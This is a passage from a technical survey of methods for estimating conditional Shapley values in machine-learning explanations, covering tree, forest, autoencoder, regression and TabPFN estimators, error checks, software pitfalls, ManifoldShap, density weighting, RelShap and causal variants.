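| 1 | 1.32 |
| very large | 1.00 |

The correct answer is 2.92. As the bandwidth grows, the estimate approaches the marginal value, because the method gives more weight to rows unlike the case. A small bandwidth avoids this but leaves few rows to average. With many known features, there may be no good bandwidth, since even the nearest row is far away. An analyst can check for this by listing the distances of the most heavily weighted rows. The method also needs numerical features, because the Mahalanobis distance is undefined for categories.

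### Trees and forests

A conditional inference tree groups similar rows using splits learned from the data. For each coalition, the method grows a tree that uses the known features to predict the unknown ones. At each node, the method uses a statistical test to choose which known feature to split on. The case x falls into one leaf, and the method draws the unknown features from the training rows in that leaf. Each draw takes all its unknown values from a single row, so their combination is one that occurs in the training data. The tree can handle both numerical and categorical features.

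The method treats all rows in a leaf as equally relevant. If the leaf in the worked case contained every row with x1 above 1, the estimate would be about 1.98 instead of 2.92. A leaf that covers a wide range of a known feature is therefore a warning sign, as is a tree with no splits, which reproduces the marginal rule. The method also requires a separate tree for each of the 2^n − 2 coalitions, which Olsen and colleagues judged infeasible for census data with 14 features, several with many categories.

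An adversarial random forest avoids growing new trees for each coalition. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, describe how it works:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately, which keeps each feature's distribution but destroys the dependence among features.
2. Train a random forest to tell real rows from shuffled ones. To succeed, its trees have to split where the dependence shows.
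3. If the forest is right more than half the time, generate new artificial rows from within its leaves and train another forest. Repeat until the accuracy drops to 50 percent or below.
4. At that point, treat the features as independent inside each leaf, and estimate each feature's distribution there separately.

The estimated distribution of a whole row is a mixture over leaves, p(x) = Σ π_l p_l(x), where π_l is the share of real data in leaf l and p_l is the product of the separate feature distributions in that leaf. To condition on x_S for any coalition S, the method keeps the same forest and gives each leaf a new weight proportional to π_l p_l(x_S). This raises the weight of leaves where x_S is likely and removes leaves where it is impossible. The method then picks a leaf at random with these weights and draws the unknown features from that leaf's distributions.

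The minimum number of rows per leaf matters most, because large leaves miss some of the dependence and very small ones produce draws that hardly vary. Blesch and colleagues used the method to measure how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature, rather than to calculate Shapley values. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) include it in their R package, *xplainfi*, as one way to estimate a conditional Shapley measure of overall importance, alongside Gaussian sampling and conditional trees. They describe the Gaussian option as fast but limited to continuous features, and the forest as flexible but requiring more computation.

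### Autoencoders

A variational autoencoder is a neural network trained to generate new rows. Its encoder turns a row into a distribution over a few hidden numbers, and its decoder turns hidden numbers back into a row. Frye and colleagues add a masked encoder, which receives only the known features. They train it to produce nearly the same distribution as the full encoder produces from the whole row. To fill in the unknown features, one draws hidden numbers from the masked encoder's distribution and passes them through the decoder.

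One network can handle all coalitions because training hides a different random set of features each time. It works with mixed data and doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, but training can be slow. For a dataset of about 3,000 abalone (a kind of shellfish) with eight features, Olsen and colleagues trained their version for 40,000 passes through the data, and the whole calculation took almost 12 hours of processor time.

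Diffusion models and normalizing flows are generative networks that could also supply the draws. Blesch and colleagues warn that deep generative models tend to need a lot of tuning and computation, and suggest that tree-based generators may suit tabular data better.

### Learning v(S) by regression

The regression estimators use the fact that, among all functions of the known features, the conditional expectation predicts f(X) with the smallest mean squared error. To estimate v(S), one can therefore run the model on every training row and fit a regression that predicts its outputs from the features in S alone. The regression's prediction for a new case is the estimate of v(S), so there is no need to generate values for the unknown features.

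The regression must be flexible enough to fit the conditional expectation. In the worked case, the correct answer for any x1 is v({1}) = 0.64 × x1² + 0.36, which a regression with a squared term can find but a straight line cannot. Because x2² is on average as large for low values of x1 as for high ones, the best line is flat and returns 1 everywhere. The analyst then gets the marginal answer instead of the conditional one.

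Separate regression fits a new model for each coalition, whereas surrogate regression fits a single model for all of them. The surrogate's input consists of the feature values, with zeros in place of the unknown ones, and a flag for each feature that marks whether it is unknown. The flags distinguish real zeros from missing values. Olsen and colleagues build the training data by applying every coalition to every row, which turns 1,000 rows into 254,000 for eight features and more than 65 million for sixteen. With a neural network, one can avoid this growth by drawing a random coalition for each row during training.

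Until recently, separate regression was practical only with models that train quickly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* avoids this limit by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a training set as part of its input and predicts new cases in one pass, without further training. Moving to another coalition only requires giving it different columns.

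Both kinds of regression learn the average output of one particular model, so they must be refitted for each new model. The Monte Carlo estimators use a fitted distribution that depends only on the features, so the same fit can help explain any number of models trained on the same data.

### Checking a learned value function

With real data, the true v(S) is unknown. Frye and colleagues proposed checking the estimate v̂(S) without it, by comparing v̂(S) with the model's full prediction f(X) on held-out cases and averaging the squared differences over cases and coalitions.

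This works because of how the error splits up. For a fixed coalition, write

f(X) − v̂(S) = [f(X) − v(S)] + [v(S) − v̂(S)]

Square both sides and average over the data. Among cases with the same known features, the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero, because v(S) is by definition the mean of f(X) in those cases. The cross term therefore vanishes, which leaves

E[(f(X) − v̂(S))²] = E[(f(X) − v(S))²] + E[(v(S) − v̂(S))²]

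The last term is the estimator's own error. The term before it is the same for every estimator, so the estimator with the lowest total also has the lowest error.

That constant term is the lowest possible score. It equals the average variance of the prediction that remains once the features in S are known, and it is zero only if those features fully determine the prediction. In the worked case, with x1 known, it is 1.18. The marginal rule scores 2.00, so its own mean squared error is 0.82. Without the constant term, we could not tell how much of the 2.00 was avoidable.

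Frye and colleagues applied the check to four datasets. For the drug survey, they could also estimate the floor from people with matching answers.

| Data | Marginal rule | Autoencoder | Surrogate network | Empirical optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
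| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

On the drug data, the surrogate removed nearly all of the marginal rule's avoidable error, and the autoencoder removed about half. After subtracting the floor, the avoidable error is 0.0198 for the marginal rule, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0005 for the surrogate. Without that subtraction, the surrogate looks only about 30 percent better than the marginal rule. The surrogate had an advantage because Frye and colleagues trained it to minimize the quantity in the table. It also varied less between training runs and needed about a tenth as many evaluations of the model.

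Where the floor is unknown, the check can rank estimators but cannot show whether the best of them is good. It also measures errors in v(S), which may cancel or add up in the Shapley values. In simulations where the true Shapley values were known, Olsen and colleagues found that estimators with low scores on the check usually had accurate Shapley values too. Because the score is an average, it can be low even when there are large errors for unusual cases, which are often the ones people want explained.

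### Which estimators work best

Olsen and colleagues simulated eight Gaussian features, with correlations between neighbouring features of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They fitted models to 1,000 training rows and explained the predictions for 250 further cases. The models ranged from a linear one to sums of curves with interactions.

The Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate when the data were Gaussian. When Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with skewed, heavy-tailed features, a method that assumed the correct skewed distribution came first, the autoencoder came second, and the Gaussian method fell behind. Conditional trees and the autoencoder did well at low and moderate correlations, and separate regressions improved as the correlation rose. Marginal sampling gives biased estimates of conditional values, but it became more competitive with only 100 training rows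 because the other methods also made large errors with so little data.

The results on real data are more useful, because no method had the right distribution built in. The table gives error-check scores for selected methods, with the TabPFN results from the 2026 paper added. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Census income |
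|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Kernel-weighted rows | 1.54 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Conditional trees | 1.39 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| Autoencoder | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.17 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
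| Separate boosted trees | 1.19 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Surrogate network, Frye and colleagues' design | 1.24 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| Separate TabPFN (version 2.5, partly trained on real data) | 1.14 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

The abalone column uses only the seven continuous features, whose average correlation is 0.89. With features this correlated, almost any method that models the dependence does far better than one that ignores it. But a bad assumption about the distribution can lose much of that improvement. For example, a method that assumed a Burr distribution, a skewed family that suits some positive data, scored 5.64.

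The best regression method tends to resemble the model being explained. The abalone model was a projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves, and separate regressions of the same type did very well. The wine model was a random forest, and separate random forests were clearly best. This is probably because if a model's output jumps at some value of a known feature, v(S) usually jumps there too, and smooth regressions fit jumps poorly.

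The surrogate network from Frye and colleagues did much worse in Olsen and colleagues' comparison than in its original experiments. Both studies included income data from the same 1994 census. The surrogate beat the autoencoder on these data in the original study, but its error was twice that of marginal sampling in the later one. Olsen and colleagues did not tune its settings on real data, to save time. They also weighted all coalitions equally, whereas Frye and colleagues used the Shapley weights, which put more emphasis on very small and very large coalitions. A surrogate's good score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another, and an analyst should repeat the check for each dataset.

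TabPFN had the lowest score in the table on the abalone and diabetes data. With all eight abalone features, it reduced the error by 3.3 percent compared with the autoencoder and took about 4 minutes instead of nearly 12 hours, although it ran on a graphics card and the autoencoder ran on an ordinary processor. The paper says that TabPFN did only slightly worse than tree-based regressions on the other two datasets. This is fair for census income, where TabPFN also took three days compared with 35 days for separate boosted trees. But it understates the gap on the wine data, where the best TabPFN version scored 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forests, and some versions did no better than marginal sampling.

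TabPFN was also much weaker as a single surrogate for all coalitions. When the researchers marked the unknown features as missing, one version scored 6.5 on the abalone data with seven features, versus about 1.14 for separate regressions (lower is better). They suspect that its artificial training data had too few examples with whole columns missing.

Monte Carlo methods do most of their computation when explaining each prediction, while regression methods do most of it beforehand, during training. In one simulation, the Monte Carlo methods with 250 draws had to run the model 15,875,000 times to explain 250 cases. Among them, the Gaussian method took about 9 seconds per explanation. Projection pursuit regressions took about 100 seconds to train and then explained all 250 cases in less than a second. Regression is therefore the only practical choice of the two for a service that must explain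 each decision immediately.

Olsen and colleagues recommend marginal sampling if the features are almost independent, and a Gaussian or similar method if its assumptions nearly hold. Otherwise, they suggest a generative method or separate regressions of the same form as the model. If there are too many features for separate regressions, they suggest using the autoencoder, using surrogates or grouping the features, but expect accuracy to fall. They tested no dataset with more than 14 features, so their rankings may not hold for datasets with more.

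### What the software calculates

*shapr* surveys the common packages, including SHAP, captum, DALEX, iml, fastshap and kernelshap, and finds that almost all estimate only marginal values. An exception is shapiq, which offers a simple tree-based regression for estimating conditional values.

The R package shapr, which has a Python version called shaprpy, includes the Gaussian, copula, kernel, conditional-tree and autoencoder methods, along with separate and surrogate regression. For entirely categorical data, it can also count how often each combination occurs. The user has to choose a method, but the package reports the error check with the results, so methods are easy to compare.

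The package also reduces the number of coalitions it evaluates. Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem with one equation per coalition, so they can be approximated from a random sample of coalitions. The package samples each coalition S together with its complement, the set of all features outside S, and corrects the weights for each coalition's probability of being sampled. In experiments by Olsen and Jullum, this approach matched the accuracy of standard sampling with only 5 to 50 percent as many coalitions. The package can keep adding coalitions until the Shapley values stabilize.

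The standard deviations that shapr prints with the Shapley values cover only this sampling of coalitions, not errors in v(S). If the Gaussian assumption is badly wrong, the values can be far off even when the printed standard deviations are tiny. Repeating the calculation with a different kind of estimator gives a better idea of the uncertainty in v(S).

SHAP's "tree_path_dependent" setting does not reliably estimate conditional expectations. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the case takes. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. But these counts reflect a known feature only if the tree has already split on it higher up.

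Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and agree in 90 percent of cases. The model is f = x2, and the case being explained has x1 = 1. The correct conditional value of v({1}) is 0.9. A tree that splits only on x2 sends half the training rows each way, so the setting returns 0.5, which is the marginal answer. A second tree that splits first on x1 and then, in both branches, on x2 makes the same predictions, but the setting returns 0.9 for it. The result therefore depends on how the training algorithm arranged the splits.

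Frye and colleagues explain their results on the drug data similarly. Trees tend to split early on the most predictive features, so the setting gives these features extra credit but is otherwise close to a marginal calculation. The paper on shapr calls the method "often (severely) biased" as an estimator of conditional values.

### Confidence intervals

Even a good estimate of v(S) comes from a limited sample, so a user may want to know how far off the result could be. For conditional values, methods for estimating this error are recent and cover only a feature's overall importance, averaged over the data. Burk and colleagues left the existing confidence intervals for such a measure out of their package because nobody had established how often they contain the true value.

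*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, from September 2026, proposes intervals with a mathematical guarantee. Its measure of importance uses the lowest value the error check can reach, which is the variance left in the prediction when some features are known. This variance falls to zero as more features become known, and the Shapley formula divides the reduction among them. In the worked case, the variance is 2 with nothing known, 1.18 with x1 known and 0 once x2 is known. The importance of x1 is therefore 0.41 and that of x2 is 1.59.

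The method splits the data into parts and fits the conditional distribution, by default a Gaussian copula, on all parts but one. It then calculates each feature's contribution for every row in the part left out, and repeats the process until each part has been left out once. The estimate is the average contribution over all rows, and the spread between rows gives its standard error.

If v(S) is an average of only 20 random draws, its random error inflates the squared difference from f(X), so the result must be corrected. Without the correction, the remaining variance of 1.18 in the worked case would come out about 0.06 too high. The method splits the draws into two halves, calculates the difference from f(X) with each half, and multiplies the two differences instead of squaring one. The errors of the two halves are independent, so the inflation disappears on average.

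In simulations with 500 rows and independent features, where conditional values are not needed, 95 percent intervals for feature importance contained the true value in 91 to 96 percent of runs. When two features had a correlation of 0.6, coverage for one of them fell to 78 percent. At a correlation of 0.9, coverage for the pair fell to 73 and 68 percent, and more data did not help. Coverage also fell, to 80 and 88 percent, when the features had a kind of dependence that a Gaussian copula cannot represent.

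When features are strongly correlated, the conditional distribution is hard to estimate, and the intervals are too narrow because the standard error does not capture all of the resulting uncertainty. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, the paper recommends reporting one importance for the whole group of correlated features, or estimating the standard error by repeating the analysis on resampled data.

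## Keeping model inputs plausible without full conditioning

Three methods are designed to avoid the impossible rows that the marginal rule creates, while giving unused features less credit than the conditional rule does. ManifoldShap discards implausible rows, a method by Yeh and colleagues gives such rows little weight, and RelShap uses known relations between features to rule them out.

### Discarding implausible rows

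Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose ManifoldShap. It fills in the unknown features as the marginal rule does, but keeps only the rows that fall inside a region Z where data are reasonably dense:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) given that (x_S, X_rest) is in Z]

The only extra quantity to estimate is whether a row lies in Z, and one classifier can answer this for every coalition. (The general definition can also start from real-world interventions, if their effects are known.)

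Taufiq and colleagues tested how ManifoldShap handles correlation, using the model f = x1 and two normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. The model ignores x2, so the marginal value of x2 is always zero. As the correlation rose, the conditional values of x2 spread away from zero. The ManifoldShap values stayed much closer to zero, but at a correlation of 0.99 they looked very similar to the conditional ones.

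Calculating the values for a single case, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, shows why. Once x1 is known, x2 adds nothing, so x2 receives credit only when it enters first. Its Shapley value under each rule is therefore half the expected value of X1 that the rule gives when only x2 is known. In the table, Z is the densest region that holds 99 percent of the data, as in the experiment.

| Correlation | Marginal value of x2 | ManifoldShap value of x2 | Conditional value of x2 |
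|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a row with x2 = 1 is inside Z if its x1 lies between −1.98 and 2.98. This excludes very few of the marginal draws, so the average barely changes. At a correlation of 0.99, Z is a thin strip along the diagonal, and x1 must lie between 0.59 and 1.39. Every remaining row has an x1 close to 1, whichever distribution it came from, so restricting the rows to Z has nearly the same effect as conditioning on x2.

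The results also depend on the size of Z. A fixed density threshold would mean different things in different datasets, so Taufiq and colleagues choose the share of the data that Z should contain. They estimate the density with a variational autoencoder or by kernel smoothing, then set the threshold at a low percentile of the densities of held-out rows. If Z holds 99.9 percent of the data instead of 99, the ManifoldShap value of x2 at a correlation of 0.85 falls from 0.20 to 0.13. But the larger region also includes more rows of a kind that was rare in the training data. In another experiment, where Z held only 80 percent of the data, the values of an ignored feature were no longer centred on zero.

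ManifoldShap never runs the model outside Z, so changing the model there cannot change the ManifoldShap values. Taufiq and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, with a model that used only race inside Z and only two invented features outside it. Marginal values ranked an invented feature first more often than race, and so did estimated conditional values, because the invented features were correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented feature first. However, this result was almost certain because the model switched rules exactly at the border of the region that ManifoldShap used. Someone trying to fool an auditor would not usually know where the border of the auditor's region is.

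ManifoldShap satisfies linearity. Its values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction inside the allowed region Z, rather than the overall average. A feature the model does not use is guaranteed a value of zero only if Z is a box, meaning the allowed range of each feature does not depend on the others. Z is rarely a box when features are strongly dependent.

The definition also requires the case being explained to lie inside Z. If Z holds 99 percent of the data, the method cannot explain the other 1 percent, and people often want explanations for those unusual cases.

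### Weighting the output by density

Yeh and colleagues use a gradual weight instead of a sharp border. They fill in the unknown features from a baseline case x′, such as the average case, and multiply the model's output by the probability density p of the resulting row:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) × p(x_S, x′_rest)

A second version averages this product over many baselines. Both versions require an estimate of the joint density, up to a constant factor. To get one, Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to tell real rows from rows in which they have masked random features. If the classifier assigns a row a probability c of being real, the row's density is roughly proportional to c/(1 − c). On a set of photographs, training this classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate network that estimates conditional values.

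Yeh and colleagues prove that the baseline version is the only value function that meets a list of requirements on the model and the density together. For example, it must be linear in both, and small changes to f × p must not cause large changes in v(S). But the requirements treat f and p as equally important, so the values explain the product f × p instead of the model. They add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), which is generally not a difference between two predictions. A feature is guaranteed a value of zero only if it affects neither the output nor the density.

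Taufiq and colleagues show that density weighting can give all the credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Their example is the model f = exp(x1²/2) with two independent standard normal features. The density p is proportional to exp(−x1²/2 − x2²/2), so the x1 terms cancel in the product f × p, which is proportional to exp(−x2²/2). The density-weighted values therefore give all the credit to x2 and none to x1.

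With density weighting, converting units can change which feature ranks first. For example, switching a temperature forecast from Celsius to kelvin adds about 273 to every prediction. This leaves marginal and conditional Shapley values unchanged but adds about 273 × p to the density-weighted v(S).

### Can someone manipulate exact conditional values?

Frye and colleagues argue that conditional values do not depend on how the model behaves away from the data, and simulations by Lin and colleagues support this. Yeh and colleagues object that even exact conditional values can change if someone alters the model where data are scarce.

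Their proof uses the model f = x1, two independent normal features, and a case with an extreme value of x2. For example, suppose the case is x1 = 0 and x2 = 4, and we add 10 to the model's output whenever x2 is between 3.9 and 4.1, which happens in only about one case in 36,000. Before the change, x2 had a conditional value of 0. Afterwards, knowing that x2 = 4 raises the expected output from about 0 to 10, so x2 gets a value of about 10.

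Both sides are right under their own assumptions. Frye and colleagues consider changes to the model on inputs that cannot occur, whereas Yeh and colleagues change it on inputs that are rare but possible. If the altered inputs have probability zero given the known features, they contribute nothing to a conditional expectation. In general, if the alteration moves the output by at most M, then

change in v(S) ≤ M × P(the row is in the altered region, given X_S = x_S)

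For known features with typical values, this probability is usually small. In the example it is 1, because any case with x2 = 4 is in the altered band. This is consistent with Miroshnikov and colleagues' guarantee that conditional values differ no more than the predictions do. The guarantee applies to averages over the data, so the values can still change a lot in a case this rare.

A classifier's predicted probability can change by at most 1, but Yeh and colleagues allow changes of any size. With no limit on M, even the average prediction is vulnerable, since changing the predictions for 1 percent of real cases by 1,000 shifts the average by 10.

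It is also doubtful whether the example counts as manipulation. The prediction for the case itself rose from 0 to 10 because of x2, so x2's conditional value should have changed. The density of the case is about 0.00005, so the density-weighted v(S) for the full coalition changes by only about 0.0005, and the explanation leaves out almost the whole change in the prediction.

Yeh and colleagues also took a network trained on census data that predicted higher incomes for one sex, and retrained it to do the reverse on implausible inputs. More than 99 percent of its predictions on test cases stayed the same. The importance of sex fell by more than half under two estimates of the conditional rule, but only slightly under density weighting.

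This shows a weakness in the estimates rather than in exact conditional values. For one estimate, Yeh and colleagues tampered with the explanation method itself by retraining the surrogate network that calculates the conditional values. For the other, they kept the density classifier's output between 0.01 and 0.99, which gave even impossible rows some weight.

### Using only known relations between features

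Some implausible rows break a rule that one can state exactly. For example, a bank's table may contain both an applicant's age and a life stage derived from it, so that every 35-year-old is "middle". Database researchers call this a functional dependency, because the first column determines the second. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, collect such rules from the database's design, from the query that built the table and from the data. Their value function is an average over rows that obey the rules:

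v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) given that (x_S, X_rest) obeys the known rules]

Otherwise, the unknown features follow the marginal rule by default, so there is no density to estimate. The method can also save computation. If age determines life stage, the coalition with age alone has the same v(S) as the coalition with both, so the model has to run only once for the two.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear model, f = αx1 + βx2. The feature x1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, and x2 is half of x1, rounded up. Their means are 4.5 and 2.5. For the case x1 = 8 and x2 = 4, the values of v are:

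- v(none) = 4.5α + 2.5β
- v(x1 only) = 8α + 4β, because x1 = 8 forces x2 = 4
- v(x2 only) = 4.5α + 4β, because Lee and colleagues draw x1 from its overall distribution here
- v(both) = 8α + 4β

The Shapley values are 3.5α + 0.75β for x1 and 0.75β for x2. The marginal rule would give 3.5α and 1.5β, so half of the credit for the x2 term has moved to x1, which determines x2.

But this calculation does not match the formal definition, because drawing x1 from its overall distribution when x2 = 4 creates rows that break the rule, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 4. Under the definition, x1 could only be 7 or 8, so v(x2 only) would be 7.5α + 4β. The result is the same as under the conditional rule.

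| Model | Marginal values of (x1, x2) | RelShap, as in the example | RelShap, as defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | (3.5, 1.5) | (4.25, 0.75) | (2.75, 2.25) |
| x1 | (3.5, 0) | (3.5, 0) | (2, 1.5) |
| x2 | (0, 1.5) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |

The difference determines how much credit unused features get. In the example's version, a derived feature that the model ignores gets zero, but x1 still gets credit if the model uses only x2. Under the definition, either feature can get credit when the model ignores it. Lee and colleagues' algorithm uses separate rules to restrict x1 given x2, and the user can leave these out, so a report should state which rules were active.

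Lee and colleagues also tested RelShap on a loan model with two features, age and life stage. The model's output depended only on whether the applicant was over 50, except that for invalid combinations it also included an amount that depended on life stage. The marginal rule produced invalid rows for 31.8 percent of coalitions, ManifoldShap for 5.1 percent, the estimated conditional rule for 4.8 percent and RelShap for none. RelShap always gave age more credit than life stage, while the other methods sometimes ranked life stage first.

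An exact conditional distribution would never pair an age with the wrong life stage, so the 4.8 percent reflects estimation error. The test therefore shows the benefit of knowing a rule instead of estimating it, but it doesn't show that the conditional rule is wrong.

RelShap does not help with dependence that follows no exact rule. Two features with a correlation of 0.99 may have no functional dependency, and RelShap then returns the ordinary marginal values. Searching the data for rules can also produce false ones. For example, if every applicant has a different income, income appears to determine every other column. Lee and colleagues warn that false rules found in small datasets would distort the explanations, and they expect users to review the rules.

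### Comparing the three methods

| | ManifoldShap | Density weighting | RelShap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of implausible rows | Discards rows outside a dense region | Multiplies their output by a small density | Excludes rows that break known rules |
| Extra quantity needed | A classifier for the region | The joint density, up to a constant | A list of correct rules |
| Values add up to | Prediction minus the average inside the region | A difference in output × density | Prediction minus the average prediction |
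| Unused feature gets zero | Guaranteed only if the region is a box | Only if it does not affect the density either | Not if it determines a feature the model uses |

RelShap is a good choice for tables with derived columns, such as age bands or totals, because the rules are known and take little work to apply. ManifoldShap suits moderate correlations that follow no exact rule, but the analyst should repeat the calculation with several region sizes and check that the ranking of features stays the same. Density weighting is hard to recommend for explaining a prediction, because its values do not add up to the prediction.

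## Writing down the causal knowledge each variant needs

Unlike the methods described so far, the remaining variants require the analyst to know something about which features cause which. Asymmetric and causal Shapley values need a rough causal order. Two others, do-Shapley values and cc-Shapley values (for "causal context"), need a full causal graph. Do-Shapley values divide the expected real-world outcome instead of the model's prediction, and cc-Shapley values are computed by observing the feature being scored and intervening on the others.

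| Values | Statistical input | Causal input |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | A background dataset | None about the world |
| Conditional | The joint distribution of the features | None |
| Asymmetric | The joint distribution of the features | A partial order |
| Causal | The joint distribution of the features | A partial order, and a label for each unordered group |
| do-Shapley | The joint distribution of features and outcome | A causal graph with identifiable effects, or a fitted structural model |
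| cc-Shapley | The joint distribution of features and outcome | A causal graph with identifiable effects, or a fitted structural model |

A structural model, in Pearl's sense, is a set of equations, one per variable. An effect is identifiable if the graph and the observed data together determine its size.

A causal graph also requires each variable to mean the same thing in every row, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out. Income meets this requirement, but the same pixel may show a face in one photograph and sky in the next, so a graph with pixels as its variables makes little sense.

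### Building a partial order

A partial order sorts the features into groups, with the rule that no feature affects a feature in an earlier group. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's age, sex, education, occupation and weekly working hours. A reasonable order is:

1. age and sex
2. education
3. occupation and hours

Most of this causal knowledge comes from the order in which things happened. A person's degree doesn't change their age, and most people finish their education before they start their current job. The relevant time is when a feature took its value, not when someone recorded it, since an application form records everything on the same day.

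In other cases, the study design can determine the causal order. If the lender had assigned applicants to a budgeting course at random, their characteristics could not have affected who took it. The course would then come after all features already fixed when it began and before any it might have changed.

The analyst needs expert knowledge where timing is unclear. For example, some nurses study for a degree while working, so their occupation affects their education. If many applicants do this, the analyst can put education and occupation in the same group, or replace education with the education each applicant had when they entered the occupation.

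The order rules out effects of later features on earlier ones, but it does not imply that every earlier feature affects every later one. It requires much less causal knowledge than a full graph. The method in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires every arrow, because it gives credit to arrows first and then adds it up for each feature. In the paper's graph for census income data, race, country and age have both direct effects and indirect effects through other features. The method came closest to a benchmark on these data, but the benchmark was calculated from the same graph, so the test could not have revealed a wrong arrow.

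### Hidden common cause or mutual influence?

Occupation and hours share a group because the order doesn't say which comes first. Such a group is called a chain component. For asymmetric values, the analyst can stop here. Causal values also require an explanation of why the features in the group depend on each other, because the explanation determines what happens when one of them changes. Heskes and colleagues allow two labels:

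- **Hidden common cause.** Something outside the data, such as having young children, affects both occupation and hours. Setting one leaves the other alone.
- **Mutual influence.** A new occupation changes a person's hours, and a wish for shorter hours changes which occupations are open to them. Setting one shifts the other.

A group with only one feature needs no label. The first label gives the right behaviour for age and sex even if they have no common cause, because changing one would not change the other.

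Data on the features may be unable to show which label is right. In the bike-rental example, the model was f = 10·x2, and the expected value of x2 was 0.8 when x1 was 1. The four causal structures from Heskes and colleagues all fit these numbers but lead to two different answers:

| Structure | Possible x1 and x2 | Expected output after setting x1 | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | Season, temperature | 8 | (4, 6) |
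| x2 causes x1 | Temperature, season | 0 | (0, 10) |
| Hidden common cause | Obesity, sleep apnea | 0 | (0, 10) |
| Mutual influence | Obesity, sleep apnea | 8 | (4, 6) |

A trial that gave a random half of the patients support to lose weight could help distinguish between the last two structures, because it would show whether their apnea improved. Adding a million more rows to the dataset would not help.

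The two answers in the table are also the marginal and conditional values from the original example. In general, if all the features are in one group, causal values equal marginal values under the first label and conditional values under the second. An analyst who knows nothing about the causal order therefore still has to choose between marginal and conditional values.

In practice, the label can be little more than a guess. In their bike-rental analysis, Heskes and colleagues chose mutual influence for temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity, explaining that they had no clue how to represent the relations among them. Not knowing the relations is a fair reason to group the four variables, but it isn't evidence for either label.

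Groups and labels also cannot express some common situations. A hidden cause such as family background may affect both education and occupation, which are in different groups. The method treats all the dependence between an earlier and a later group as the effect of the earlier one, so it would overstate education's effect on occupation if a good family background helps with both. Merging the two groups under the first label makes the opposite mistake of assuming that education has no effect on occupation. Representing both the effect and the hidden cause requires a full graph.

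### Effects that the data can and cannot determine

Even with the correct graph, it may be impossible to calculate an effect from observational data. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give an example where it is possible. Age affects both education and salary, education affects salary partly through seniority, and there are no hidden common causes. The effect of setting education to e is then

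E[salary given do(education = e)] = the average, over everyone's ages, of E[salary given e and age]

Suppose half the employees are under 40. Among them, the average salary is 30,000 without a degree and 40,000 with one. Among older employees, the averages are 50,000 and 60,000. Eighty percent of the younger employees have a degree, compared with 20 percent of the older ones.

Employees with a degree earn 0.8 × 40,000 + 0.2 × 60,000 = 44,000 on average, and those without earn 46,000, so a degree appears to lower pay. The formula instead weights both age groups equally, which gives 50,000 with a degree and 40,000 without. It does not hold seniority fixed, because part of the effect of a degree comes through seniority.

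Now suppose a hidden variable affects both a feature and the outcome. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, give two models that have this graph and fit the same data. To make them concrete, let X be a student's hours of tutoring and Y the exam score, each measured relative to its average, and let U be the student's unrecorded difficulty with the subject. U and the noise E are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. In both models, students get tutoring in proportion to their difficulty, so X = U.

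- Model 1: Y = X − U + E. Tutoring raises the score, and difficulty lowers it by the same amount.
- Model 2: Y = E. Neither has any effect.

Because X always equals U in the data, the two effects in model 1 cancel, and both models produce scores unrelated to tutoring. But giving every student 2 units of tutoring regardless of difficulty would raise the average score by 2 under model 1 and leave it unchanged under model 2. The effect of tutoring is therefore not identifiable from this kind of data, however much is collected.

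Software may not warn the user when an effect is not identifiable. Parafita and colleagues fit one structural model to the data and then use it to simulate any intervention they need. If an effect is identifiable, every structural model that has the right graph and fits the data perfectly gives the same answer. Otherwise, a fitted model still returns a number, but that number depends on which equations the analyst chose.

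Explaining a model's prediction requires less causal knowledge than explaining the actual outcome. The model's output replaces the outcome in the causal graph, and it depends only on the model's inputs. A hidden common cause of occupation and loan default therefore does no harm, because one can run the model to see how its output responds to occupation. But a hidden common cause of education and occupation is still a problem, because it obscures how much changing education would change occupation.

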